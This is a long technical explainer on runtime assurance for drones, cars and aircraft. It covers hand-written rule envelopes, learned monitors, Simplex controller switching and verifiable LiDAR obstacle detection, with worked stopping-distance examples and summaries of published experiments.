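# Combining hand-specified rule envelopes with learned monitors in runtime safety architectures

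## The basic parts: rule envelopes, learned monitors and fallbacks

Runtime assurance means checking a machine's commands while it operates and overriding those that would make it unsafe. Engineers use it on aircraft, robots and road vehicles whose main control software, now often built on neural networks, is too complex to verify in advance. In commercial aviation, for example, developers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Learned controllers are often too complex for developers to show this.

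The primary controller normally drives the machine, but nobody trusts it to be safe on its own. Engineers can add two kinds of protection. A rule envelope is a set of allowed states or actions that people write down and software checks at run time. A learned monitor is a trained model that scores how abnormal or dangerous the current situation or plan looks. When either raises an alarm, a simpler fallback behaviour can take over, such as braking, landing or handing control to a verified controller.

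The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map, so it is a rule envelope with a fallback and no learned monitor.

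### One control cycle of a delivery drone

A delivery drone descending to a customer's garden repeats the same cycle many times a second. An estimator combines readings from cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors into a state estimate of the drone's position, speed and tilt. The primary controller uses this estimate and the goal to compute a proposed command, such as to descend at one metre per second. Checks follow, and then switching logic selects which controller's command reaches the motors, either the proposal or a substitute. The motors carry out this executed command. The flight software of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, follows the same path from sensors through estimator and controller to motors.

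The rule envelope runs downstream of the estimator and compares the state estimate, and sometimes the proposed command, with numerical limits. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a page of the autopilot's manual, lists typical limits that an operator sets by hand: a cylinder around the take-off point that the drone must not leave (a geofence), minimum battery levels, and a maximum error in the estimated position. The learned monitor usually takes a different input, the camera image itself, which contains much that the state estimate leaves out.

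A good rule must trigger early enough for the fallback to work. PX4's ordinary geofence triggers only after the drone has crossed it. A newer option adds a second boundary inside the first. For a multi-rotor drone, the manual sets the minimum gap between them at the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is top speed and a is deceleration. A drone with a top speed of 12 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared needs a gap of at least 24 metres. The manual advises a wider margin to allow for tailwind, position error and control delays.

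The gap exists because a state can be allowed without being recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. The recoverable set contains only those states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. For a vehicle braking in a straight line towards an obstacle at distance d, these are the states where v² ≤ 2ad, where v is the vehicle's speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. Each metre travelled under full braking reduces both sides by 2a, so the inequality continues to hold until the vehicle stops. A rule that starts full braking no later than the point where v² = 2ad therefore keeps the vehicle from hitting the obstacle, whatever the primary controller proposes, and few learned components come with a safety argument this strong.

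### What each layer misses

The proof covers only distance, speed and deceleration. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a delivery-style drone whose landing zone is full of burning debris. The drone can reach the zone at a safe speed without touching anything on the way, so it violates no constraint on its state, but landing there is still a bad idea. They call such cases semantic failure modes, because the danger lies in what the scene means for the task. Adding rules helps only with hazards that someone has thought of. Rules for cars have the same limitation. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing runtime filters mostly check collisions, drivable area and local manoeuvres, and do not establish whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

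Rules can also fail because their inputs are wrong or missing. If perception omits a pedestrian, reasoning about the remaining objects may be formally correct but wrong about the physical scene. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about all checks that rely on a model of the scene. The PX4 manual contains a simpler example. One of its battery rules sends the drone home when the remaining flight time drops to the time needed for the return. With some batteries, there is no estimate of remaining flight time if the operator has never entered a capacity. The rule then never triggers, and the pilot is not warned that it is inactive.

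A learned monitor can catch some of the hazards that the rules miss. A model that compares the current image with thousands of images from uneventful flights may flag the burning pad even though nobody wrote a rule about fire. The burning pad is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data engineers used to train or calibrate a model. Learned components tend to become unreliable on such inputs. But an unfamiliar object, such as a garden ornament beside the pad, may be harmless, and a familiar sight, such as a person stepping onto the pad, may be dangerous. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should judge whether the whole robot can still cope, and not only how one model inside it performs.

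The weakness of learned monitors is that their error rates are hard to estimate for the unusual events that justify having a monitor. Engineers measure those rates on recorded cases, and any recording contains few such events. The main reason for combining rules with monitors is that a rule covers only a known set of conditions, while a monitor covers more but with a reliability that nobody can state exactly.

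### Missed detections, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor typically produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can fail to raise an alarm in a dangerous situation (a missed detection) or raise one in a safe situation (a false alarm). The missed detection rate is the share of dangerous cases without an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases with one.

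Suppose a landing monitor scores approaches from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (very strange), and its makers test it on 100 dangerous and 1,000 safe approaches. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

| Alarm if score exceeds | Dangerous approaches missed (of 100) | Missed detection rate | Safe approaches interrupted (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2% | 200 | 20% |
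| 0.5 | 8 | 8% | 60 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 20% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 45% | 2 | 0.2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better monitor. The test also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in service, where danger is far rarer. If one landing in 10,000 is dangerous, a threshold of 0.5 produces about 600 false alarms for every real one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts that to about 20, but the monitor then misses nearly half of the dangerous landings.

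Whether false alarms or misses are worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues observe that for lift doors, false alarms are tolerable but missing a person is not. For Auto GCAS, false alarms were the greater concern. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then miss every real collision. A 1995 study looked for the right moment to start the manoeuvre by having pilots fly at the ground and begin the recovery themselves when they reached their limit of comfort. The designers concluded that a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare is not a nuisance. So rules also have thresholds, which may depend on people's tolerance as much as on physics.

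A common way to set a learned monitor's alarm threshold uses only normal data. Engineers score past uneventful observations and put the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of those observations would have set off an alarm. This fixes the false alarm rate on the old data but not the missed detection rate, because the data include no dangerous cases. Conformal prediction, a more careful way to set a threshold from held-out examples, bounds an error rate if future cases resemble those examples statistically. Zheng and colleagues argue that thresholds from testing are empirical evidence about a system, and that calibration does not turn them into a formal guarantee.

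An error rate that looks acceptable for a single check can also become unacceptable over repeated attempts. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly admits an unsafe command 5% of the time, behind a planner that submits another candidate after each refusal. If every candidate is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the planner is not adversarial. Wan and colleagues propose certifying a whole set of permitted commands at once, so that the error rate applies to the set and does not grow with the number of attempts.

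### A fallback is a manoeuvre with its own risks

Landing as a fallback can be dangerous for a drone. Wessling (2022), in *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia*, reported that a Wing delivery drone came down on an 11,000-volt power line in Queensland, Australia, in September 2022 during what the company called a precautionary controlled landing. The drone caught fire and fell. Around 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and another 300 for three hours, although Digital Trends reported that the utility had switched off the supply to inspect the damage. In November 2026, an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, and federal regulators opened an investigation. It is for the investigators to determine whether a fallback played any part.

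A fallback must be able to bring the machine to a region where it can then stay safely under the fallback, such as on the ground in an empty field. Engineers call this region a recovery set. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its recovery set may be a circle that it can fly without hitting anything. The fallback also depends on working parts. When a PX4 drone on an autonomous flight loses its position estimate, the software tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it tries to land under control, which requires a valid local position. If that isn't possible either, it descends. Each successive option relies less on the sensors but gives less control over where the drone lands.

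A faulty navigation unit could in principle cause Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed or during aerial refuelling.

### Four ways to connect the layers

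An alarm has to change something, and designers have four main ways to arrange that.

A runtime safety architecture can switch controllers, with the fallback replacing the primary controller entirely. The Simplex architecture does this by pairing an untrusted controller with a verified one. Switching is simple to analyse, but control may flip back and forth near the switching boundary, which wears the motors and makes the ride unpleasant for any passengers.

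Runtime safety architectures can filter single actions. The primary controller stays in charge, and software blocks or replaces only the unsafe command, often with the closest safe one. Shields, which block unsafe actions of a learning agent, work this way. Filters that solve for the closest safe command intervene more smoothly than a switch between controllers, but they need more computation. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that the filter handles small violations and the system switches controllers when the assumptions behind the primary one fail.

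An alarm can constrain the planner by limiting the plans it may make. In work by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, once a drone's monitor flags an anomaly, the drone may continue only along paths from which it can still reach alternative landing sites.

They can also warn a slower decision-maker, such as a remote operator or a large language model. This gives better judgement, but the drone keeps moving while it waits for an answer. A warning alone offers no protection if the answer comes too late, so the language-model drone also uses the constrained planner, which keeps the alternatives open until an answer arrives.

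### Authority, thresholds and assumptions

Designs that look alike on a diagram can differ in which part has control and when control passes to another, how the designers set the alarm threshold, and which assumptions the guarantee depends on.

Authority is the power to decide which command the machine executes at a given moment. Zheng and colleagues separate it from capability. A learned controller may be the most capable part of the system and still hold authority only under certain conditions. The rules for returning control matter as much as the rules for taking it away. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the alarm clears, whereas a latched one waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and the pilot can interrupt it. By default, PX4 holds position for a set time before most fallbacks so that a person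 can notice and override.

It helps to know where a threshold comes from, because thresholds from different sources fail differently when conditions change. The stopping distance comes from mechanics, the 1.5 seconds from what makes pilots nervous, and the 95th percentile from data on past flights.

Wan and colleagues give three conditions for a guarantee to hold after any change of primary controller. The primary controller must have no route to the motors that bypasses the checks, the fallback must have its own safety case, and the probability that the set of permitted commands contains an unsafe one must be known and small. The chance of a violation is then at most the sum of this probability over all steps, plus the residual risk in the fallback's safety case. At ten checks a second, a 20-minute flight has 12,000 steps, so a risk of one in a million per step adds 1.2% to this bound.

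They also prove a limit that applies to every design. When two situations call for different actions but produce the same sensor readings, such as a clear pad and a pad with a wire too thin for the camera, the probability of admitting an unsafe action in one and the probability of refusing the useful action in the other must add up to at least 1. A check that lets the drone onto the wire at most 1% of the time will therefore let it onto the clear pad at most 1% of the time. If the readings are partly distinguishable, this minimum falls in proportion to how distinguishable they are. A learned monitor can thus improve on a rule envelope when it uses information that the rule ignores, such as the smoke in a camera image, but no threshold will let it detect a wire that the sensors never registered.

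## Simplex switching from an untrusted controller to a verified one

The Simplex architecture began as a way to replace a plant's control software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a factory whose research department had found a process change that improved yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

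Critical systems often run identical software on several computers and let them vote, but voting does not make upgrades safer. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture runs two different controllers, which can issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements. The primary controller can therefore be new and complicated, and in recent versions it is usually a neural network. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify, and engineers must verify both it and the logic that switches between the two.

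Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with an example in which engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange the list, and check whether the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The output is then always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

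Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore checks a weaker property: whether the machine would still be in a state that the verified controller can handle after executing the command. If so, the system accepts the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one is stable. This limits how the normal controller may fly the aircraft, even on flights when the secondary one never takes over.

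### The switching rule

The machine keeps moving between the switching logic's periodic checks, so a machine that is recoverable at one check may not be at the next. The primary controller may therefore act for one more period only if its worst possible command would still leave the machine in the recoverable set at the end of that period.

Take a vehicle approaching a wall at 10 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. Until the next check, however, the primary controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If v is the current speed, a the worst acceleration, b the braking deceleration and T the time between checks, the vehicle could travel vT + ½aT² before the next check and reach a speed of v + aT. It would then need another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The primary controller may continue only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

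d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Speed at the next check | Braking distance from that speed | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (continuous checking) | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | about 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | about 17.4 m |

Checking every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1 thus costs the primary controller about six metres of road. (The safe following distance in responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, rests on a similar worst-case calculation.)

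The rule is safe by induction. If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, then at each check either it is certain to be recoverable at the next check, or the rule applies the brakes now, while the vehicle can still recover. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

The argument depends on the values assumed for the vehicle. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that starts braking 11.4 metres from the wall hits it at about 5.6 m/s. The argument also depends on the distance measurement, a problem that a later design called Perception Simplex addresses.

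Assuming the worst command is often too cautious. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead checks the command that the primary controller proposes. If the vehicle's primary controller is already braking gently at 1 m/s², for example, it can keep control until about 10.8 metres from the wall instead of 11.4. The paper describes several ways to make the check. The software can simulate the machine for one time step, or compute every state it could reach within that step. A cruder method is to shrink the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state can move in one step, and to switch whenever the machine leaves the smaller set.

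### Computing the recoverable set

For a braking vehicle, the recoverable set follows from an elementary physics formula. An aircraft or a balancing robot has many interacting variables, so engineers usually have to use a region they can prove is recoverable, which may be much smaller than the full recoverable set.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number, somewhat like energy, that is zero at the desired resting point and keeps falling while the verified controller runs. A machine that starts below a certain level therefore stays below it. If every state below that level is safe, all of them are recoverable. In practice this set of states is often an ellipsoid, because software can test whether a state lies inside one with a few multiplications.

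A barrier certificate is less demanding, since the machine need not settle at a resting point. It is a function whose zero level separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and engineers prove that the machine never crosses this boundary under the verified controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions from such a certificate that take little computation. Its experiments used a neural controller for a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with several energy sources. The microgrid stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs, and the switch happened only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

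Reachability analysis computes all the states a machine could enter from its current one, given its possible commands and disturbances. Doing this while the machine runs avoids planning for every starting state in advance. On a balancing pendulum with limited motor power, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* more than doubled the region an earlier method could verify, and the computation ran on small embedded processors. The analysis requires much more computation as the number of variables grows.

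A small region is safe but limits use of the primary controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a Simplex design kept a wheeled robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as intended, but lowered its average speed. A larger region would have let the primary controller drive for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) therefore uses several verified controllers and constructs a safe region for the current context while the robot drives. The system can switch between the verified controllers as well as to and from the primary one. It kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it worked with a primary controller trained by imitating examples.

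All these methods start from a mathematical model of the machine, and a damaged motor or a flat tyre can make the model wrong. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor that can also trigger the switch, alongside the usual rule about leaving the safe region. They show that this design, with a fault-tolerant verified controller, handles a class of software and physical failures.

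### Returning control to the primary controller

In the classical design, a primary controller that proposes an unrecoverable command stays disabled until a person re-enables it. This suits a faulty software upgrade but not a delivery robot, which would crawl through the rest of its route because of one bad command.

To keep control from flipping back and forth, Phan and colleagues require a greater distance from obstacles for the untrusted controller to regain control than to keep it. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At top speed, it needs another 0.2 metres to brake, plus a centimetre to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. The verified controller takes over if the next command would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle at top speed, and it returns control only once the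 distance reaches 0.81 metres. The switching logic still checks every command after the return, so a badly chosen return condition makes the machine switch more often but does not make it unsafe.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the primary controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, but the software only simulates their effects and penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. In tests from 1,000 starting positions with no fallback, retraining reduced the number of runs that met the switching condition from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement comes partly from learning that one course.

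In another experiment, Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, and no command can remove insulin already delivered, so the switch has to come well before blood sugar falls too low. Control returned to the primary controller once it ran for ten time steps in a simulation without triggering another switch. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

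*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the return to the untrusted controller as a planning problem. While the fallback drives a simulated car, a tree search explores 500 possible futures in which the weather, traffic and sensor condition may change. It chooses between the controllers by weighing speed against the likelihood of a collision, with a penalty for repeated switching. The search is slow, but delay matters less for the return than for the original switch because the car is already in its safer mode. Hand-written rules also prevent a return at intersections and roundabouts and during lane changes.

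Luo and colleagues tested the planning design in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 30 runs on each track. On one track, the median travel time fell from 565 seconds with one-way switching to 362 seconds. They also tested a two-way design that looked only one step ahead. With a camera permanently blocked, the one-step design failed to finish the first track in 10 of 30 runs, while the planning design always finished. On the second track, the one-step design failed in 15 runs and the planning design in 6.

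The guarantee of classical Simplex does not apply to these results. In the experiments, a neural network trained on past simulations determined when to switch to the fallback, although the design can also use a verified rule. The fallback was CARLA's autopilot, which failed to finish the second track in all 30 runs. One-way Simplex, which could not switch back from the autopilot, also failed every time. The planning design finished all 30 runs when the sensors worked, partly because it could return control to the less trusted controller.

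*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands in proportions that a learning algorithm adjusts. This could help with devices such as pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control. But a proof about the verified controller does not automatically cover a mixture. For example, if the vehicle approaching the wall averaged full braking with the worst acceleration, it would slow at only 1.5 m/s² and need 33 metres to stop.

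### Checking stored plans instead of verifying the fallback

Verifying a fallback in advance can be as hard as verifying the controller it backs up. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for this advance verification in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The switching logic always stores one complete sequence of commands that it has already checked, such as steering a car to the side of the road and stopping there.

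At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and an unverified backup planner extends it into a sequence that should end in a state where the machine can remain safely. The switching logic then simulates the whole sequence. If every state is allowed and the machine can remain safely in the final one indefinitely, the new sequence replaces the stored one and the machine executes its first command. If the sequence fails this check, the planner crashes, or the check takes too long, the machine executes the next command of the stored sequence. The primary controller regains control as soon as a new sequence passes.

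The machine starts with a safe sequence in storage, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so every command it executes belongs to a safe sequence. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at every step without causing a collision. Designers need to verify the check and the model it uses for simulation, rather than the controllers.

A system that rejected every new proposal would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions for the primary controller to keep control throughout: each of its commands must leave some safe continuation, the planner must always find one, and the check must accept every safe sequence.

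In one test, Mehmood and colleagues simulated F-16 jets flying towards each other across a circle. The backup planner used neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, and when the networks alone controlled three jets, two came within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four jets, both methods were safe, but the networks alone took longer detours and kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet.

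With fifteen jets, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. This thin margin is acceptable only because the simulated jets behave exactly as the model predicts. If there were wind or sensor errors, the check would have to cover a range of possible positions. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds, but they doubt that one existing reachability tool would scale to the fifteen jets' 240 variables.

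Computing time is a limit even without uncertainty. The researchers' laptop simulated one jet about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a 60-second plan for each of fifteen jets, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the controller issues a new command every two seconds. The jets would remain safe in the meantime but would be following old plans.

### A balancing pendulum and a rover with neural controllers

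Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical Simplex systems with neural networks as primary controllers. The hardware matters because Sha's argument holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software. Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor, the fallback and the connection to the motors are in the other. A crash or intrusion on the neural network's side therefore cannot directly affect the motors.

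The first system is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that must balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its fallback is a simple linear controller. The monitor is a Lyapunov-type rule envelope. It combines the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. The monitor runs every two milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 samples, the slowest took 3.98 milliseconds, within the limit of 4.

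When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the neural network drove it towards instability. The fallback took over, steadied the rod and returned control. But the monitor does not follow the full switching rule, because it checks the current state without predicting the next one. A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but left the prediction out to save computing time, arguing that their ellipsoid was conservative and that the problem never occurred in their tests. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no point on the ellipsoid's boundary from which the fallback failed, though they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

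The second system is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor using a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a camera. The monitor uses only the laser distances ahead and at 45 degrees to either side, because camera images are harder to interpret reliably. These distances define three zones around obstacles. The fallback caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. The fallback therefore filters individual commands in the outer two zones and takes control away completely only in the innermost one.

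The wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so the researchers found the zone distances by experiment instead of calculating them. They then drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second to confirm that it stopped in time. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and equally cautious side zones would have caused many false stops. The smaller distances were adequate because the network normally drives at no more than 1 metre per second.

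In one test, a cardboard box landed in front of the moving rover, and the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. In another, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast, but the speed caps slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the course without an emergency stop. These demonstrations on one course of about 20 metres do not provide a failure rate. Neither system uses a learned monitor. Nesti and colleagues leave methods such as out-of-distribution detection to future work.

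### A wrapper that changed the driving without an alarm

A learned driving model may be dangerous because it misunderstands an instruction, which distances and speeds do not reveal. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex wrapper for such errors on LMDrive, a vision-language-action model that takes images and text and outputs a planned path. They mainly aimed to improve the text. The original system might receive "turn left" and a separate warning about pedestrians, whereas the enriched text tells it to turn left but first yield to the pedestrian five metres away.

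Li and colleagues' monitor consists of two hand-written rules. Before a junction where the route turns left or right, the end of the planned path must point at least 20 degrees to the correct side. When the car applies the throttle, it must start moving within about 1.5 seconds. If the car breaks either rule, CARLA's rule-based traffic controller takes over for at least a second. Li and colleagues describe this as a heuristic filter without a formal guarantee. The traffic controller also has access to the simulator's map and the true positions of other road users, which a real-world fallback would lack.

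The researchers ran each configuration five times on 16 CARLA routes in eight towns. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route the car completes multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The table shows results for a version of LMDrive they fine-tuned on ranked examples of good and bad driving.

| Configuration | Mean driving score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LMDrive | 32.49 | 29.15 to 35.83 |
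| With the direction-conflict monitor | 33.17 | 31.75 to 34.59 |
| With enriched text | 40.45 | 36.66 to 44.24 |
| With enriched text and the monitor | 35.74 | 34.37 to 37.11 |
| With a time-to-collision rule | 22.02 | 17.95 to 26.09 |

Li and colleagues logged 96 route runs, half with the original text and half with the enriched text. Neither of the monitor's rules fired in any run, so the fallback never drove the car. Even so, adding the monitor to the enriched text was associated with a drop of 4.71 points.

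They attribute this to the wrapper, which limits steering to 0.8 and throttle to 0.9 (out of a maximum of 1) on every frame, whether or not a rule has fired. With the original text, the model steers cautiously and rarely reaches these limits. With the enriched text, it gets earlier warning of hazards and makes sharper evasive manoeuvres. The wrapper then prevents it from completing them, and a partial manoeuvre can be worse than none.

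This account fits the data, but the evidence for it is indirect. The confidence intervals with and without the monitor overlap slightly, between 36.66 and 37.11. The researchers treat non-overlapping intervals as a meaningful difference, so the fall is not established by their own criterion, although they call it systematic because the scores with the monitor varied little. No alarms occurred in the logged runs, so the controller never switched, but this does not show that the steering limit caused the fall. Li and colleagues expect loosening the limit to resolve the conflict, and a run with the rules active and the limit removed would test this directly.

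The evidence against the time-to-collision rule is stronger. This rule brakes hard whenever the car would hit something within two seconds at its current speed. It reduced the score from 32.49 to 22.02, and the intervals are far apart. False alarms made the car stop and start repeatedly until it ran out of time on its routes. The infraction score, where 1 means no violations, also worsened from 0.754 to 0.658, so the extra braking did not make the driving safer.

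A fixed two-second threshold does not match the recoverable set. Decelerating at 5 m/s², as in the wall example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second can stop within 2.5 metres, but the rule makes it brake 10 metres before a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, both distances are 40 metres. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 90 metres to stop, but the rule would start braking only 60 metres before the obstacle.

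## Synergistic Simplex and the use of learned perception by the rule layer

A rule about stopping distance can protect a car only from obstacles the car has detected. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In each, the perception system had missed or ignored something in the car's path (a truck in two crashes, a crash cushion in one and a pedestrian in one). Because of this pattern, they put a second detector beside the learned one, though the perception failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

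The second detector only has to determine whether something solid is there and how far away it is. A car can avoid both a pedestrian and a rubbish bin without telling them apart. The detector may underestimate an obstacle's distance, which makes the ride slower and less comfortable, but it must not overestimate it by much. This detector and the checks that use it form a rule layer, which is a rule envelope with its own perception.

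### A detector with a known range

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR algorithm that involves no learning. The scanner has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which must hit the road. It then works upwards, computing the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near 0 degrees. When it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

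If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the line between the two points is vertical. The slope then goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. The algorithm therefore always detects an obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit it. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on the angle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the two-beam condition to air taxis.

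The beams fan out, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch two of them. Beams 0.3 degrees apart, for example, are about 10 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 39 centimetres apart at 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues fit a straight line that never lies below the exact minimum height. Detection is certain for an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. They extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, sloping roads and measurement noise.

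The bound assumes that an obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam (about 17 centimetres at 75 metres) and that every beam that hits something solid returns to the sensor. Fog, dust, rain and transparent surfaces can violate the second assumption. The proof also covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. The full algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and an error there could in principle remove a real obstacle.

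The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison matched 7,402 to the detector's output. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the dataset's label was too large or misplaced, and in 10 the detector had split a vehicle into more than one box. The total counts the same vehicle again in successive frames, so it represents far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

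### From detection range to a safe speed

A known detection range yields a maximum safe speed. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin, L the computing delay and a the braking deceleration. A car at speed v travels vL before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. Setting the sum equal to D gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the rear of a stationary car, 0.75 metres tall, Bansal and colleagues assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. Their speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a D of about 21 metres. The simulated sensor had a range of 100 metres, but beyond about 21 metres the gaps between its beams are too wide to guarantee detection. The slowest computations they measured took about 0.048 seconds in total, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. Weather has a larger effect, since by their rule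 of thumb haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth, and a range of 10 metres would lower the limit to about 12 m/s.

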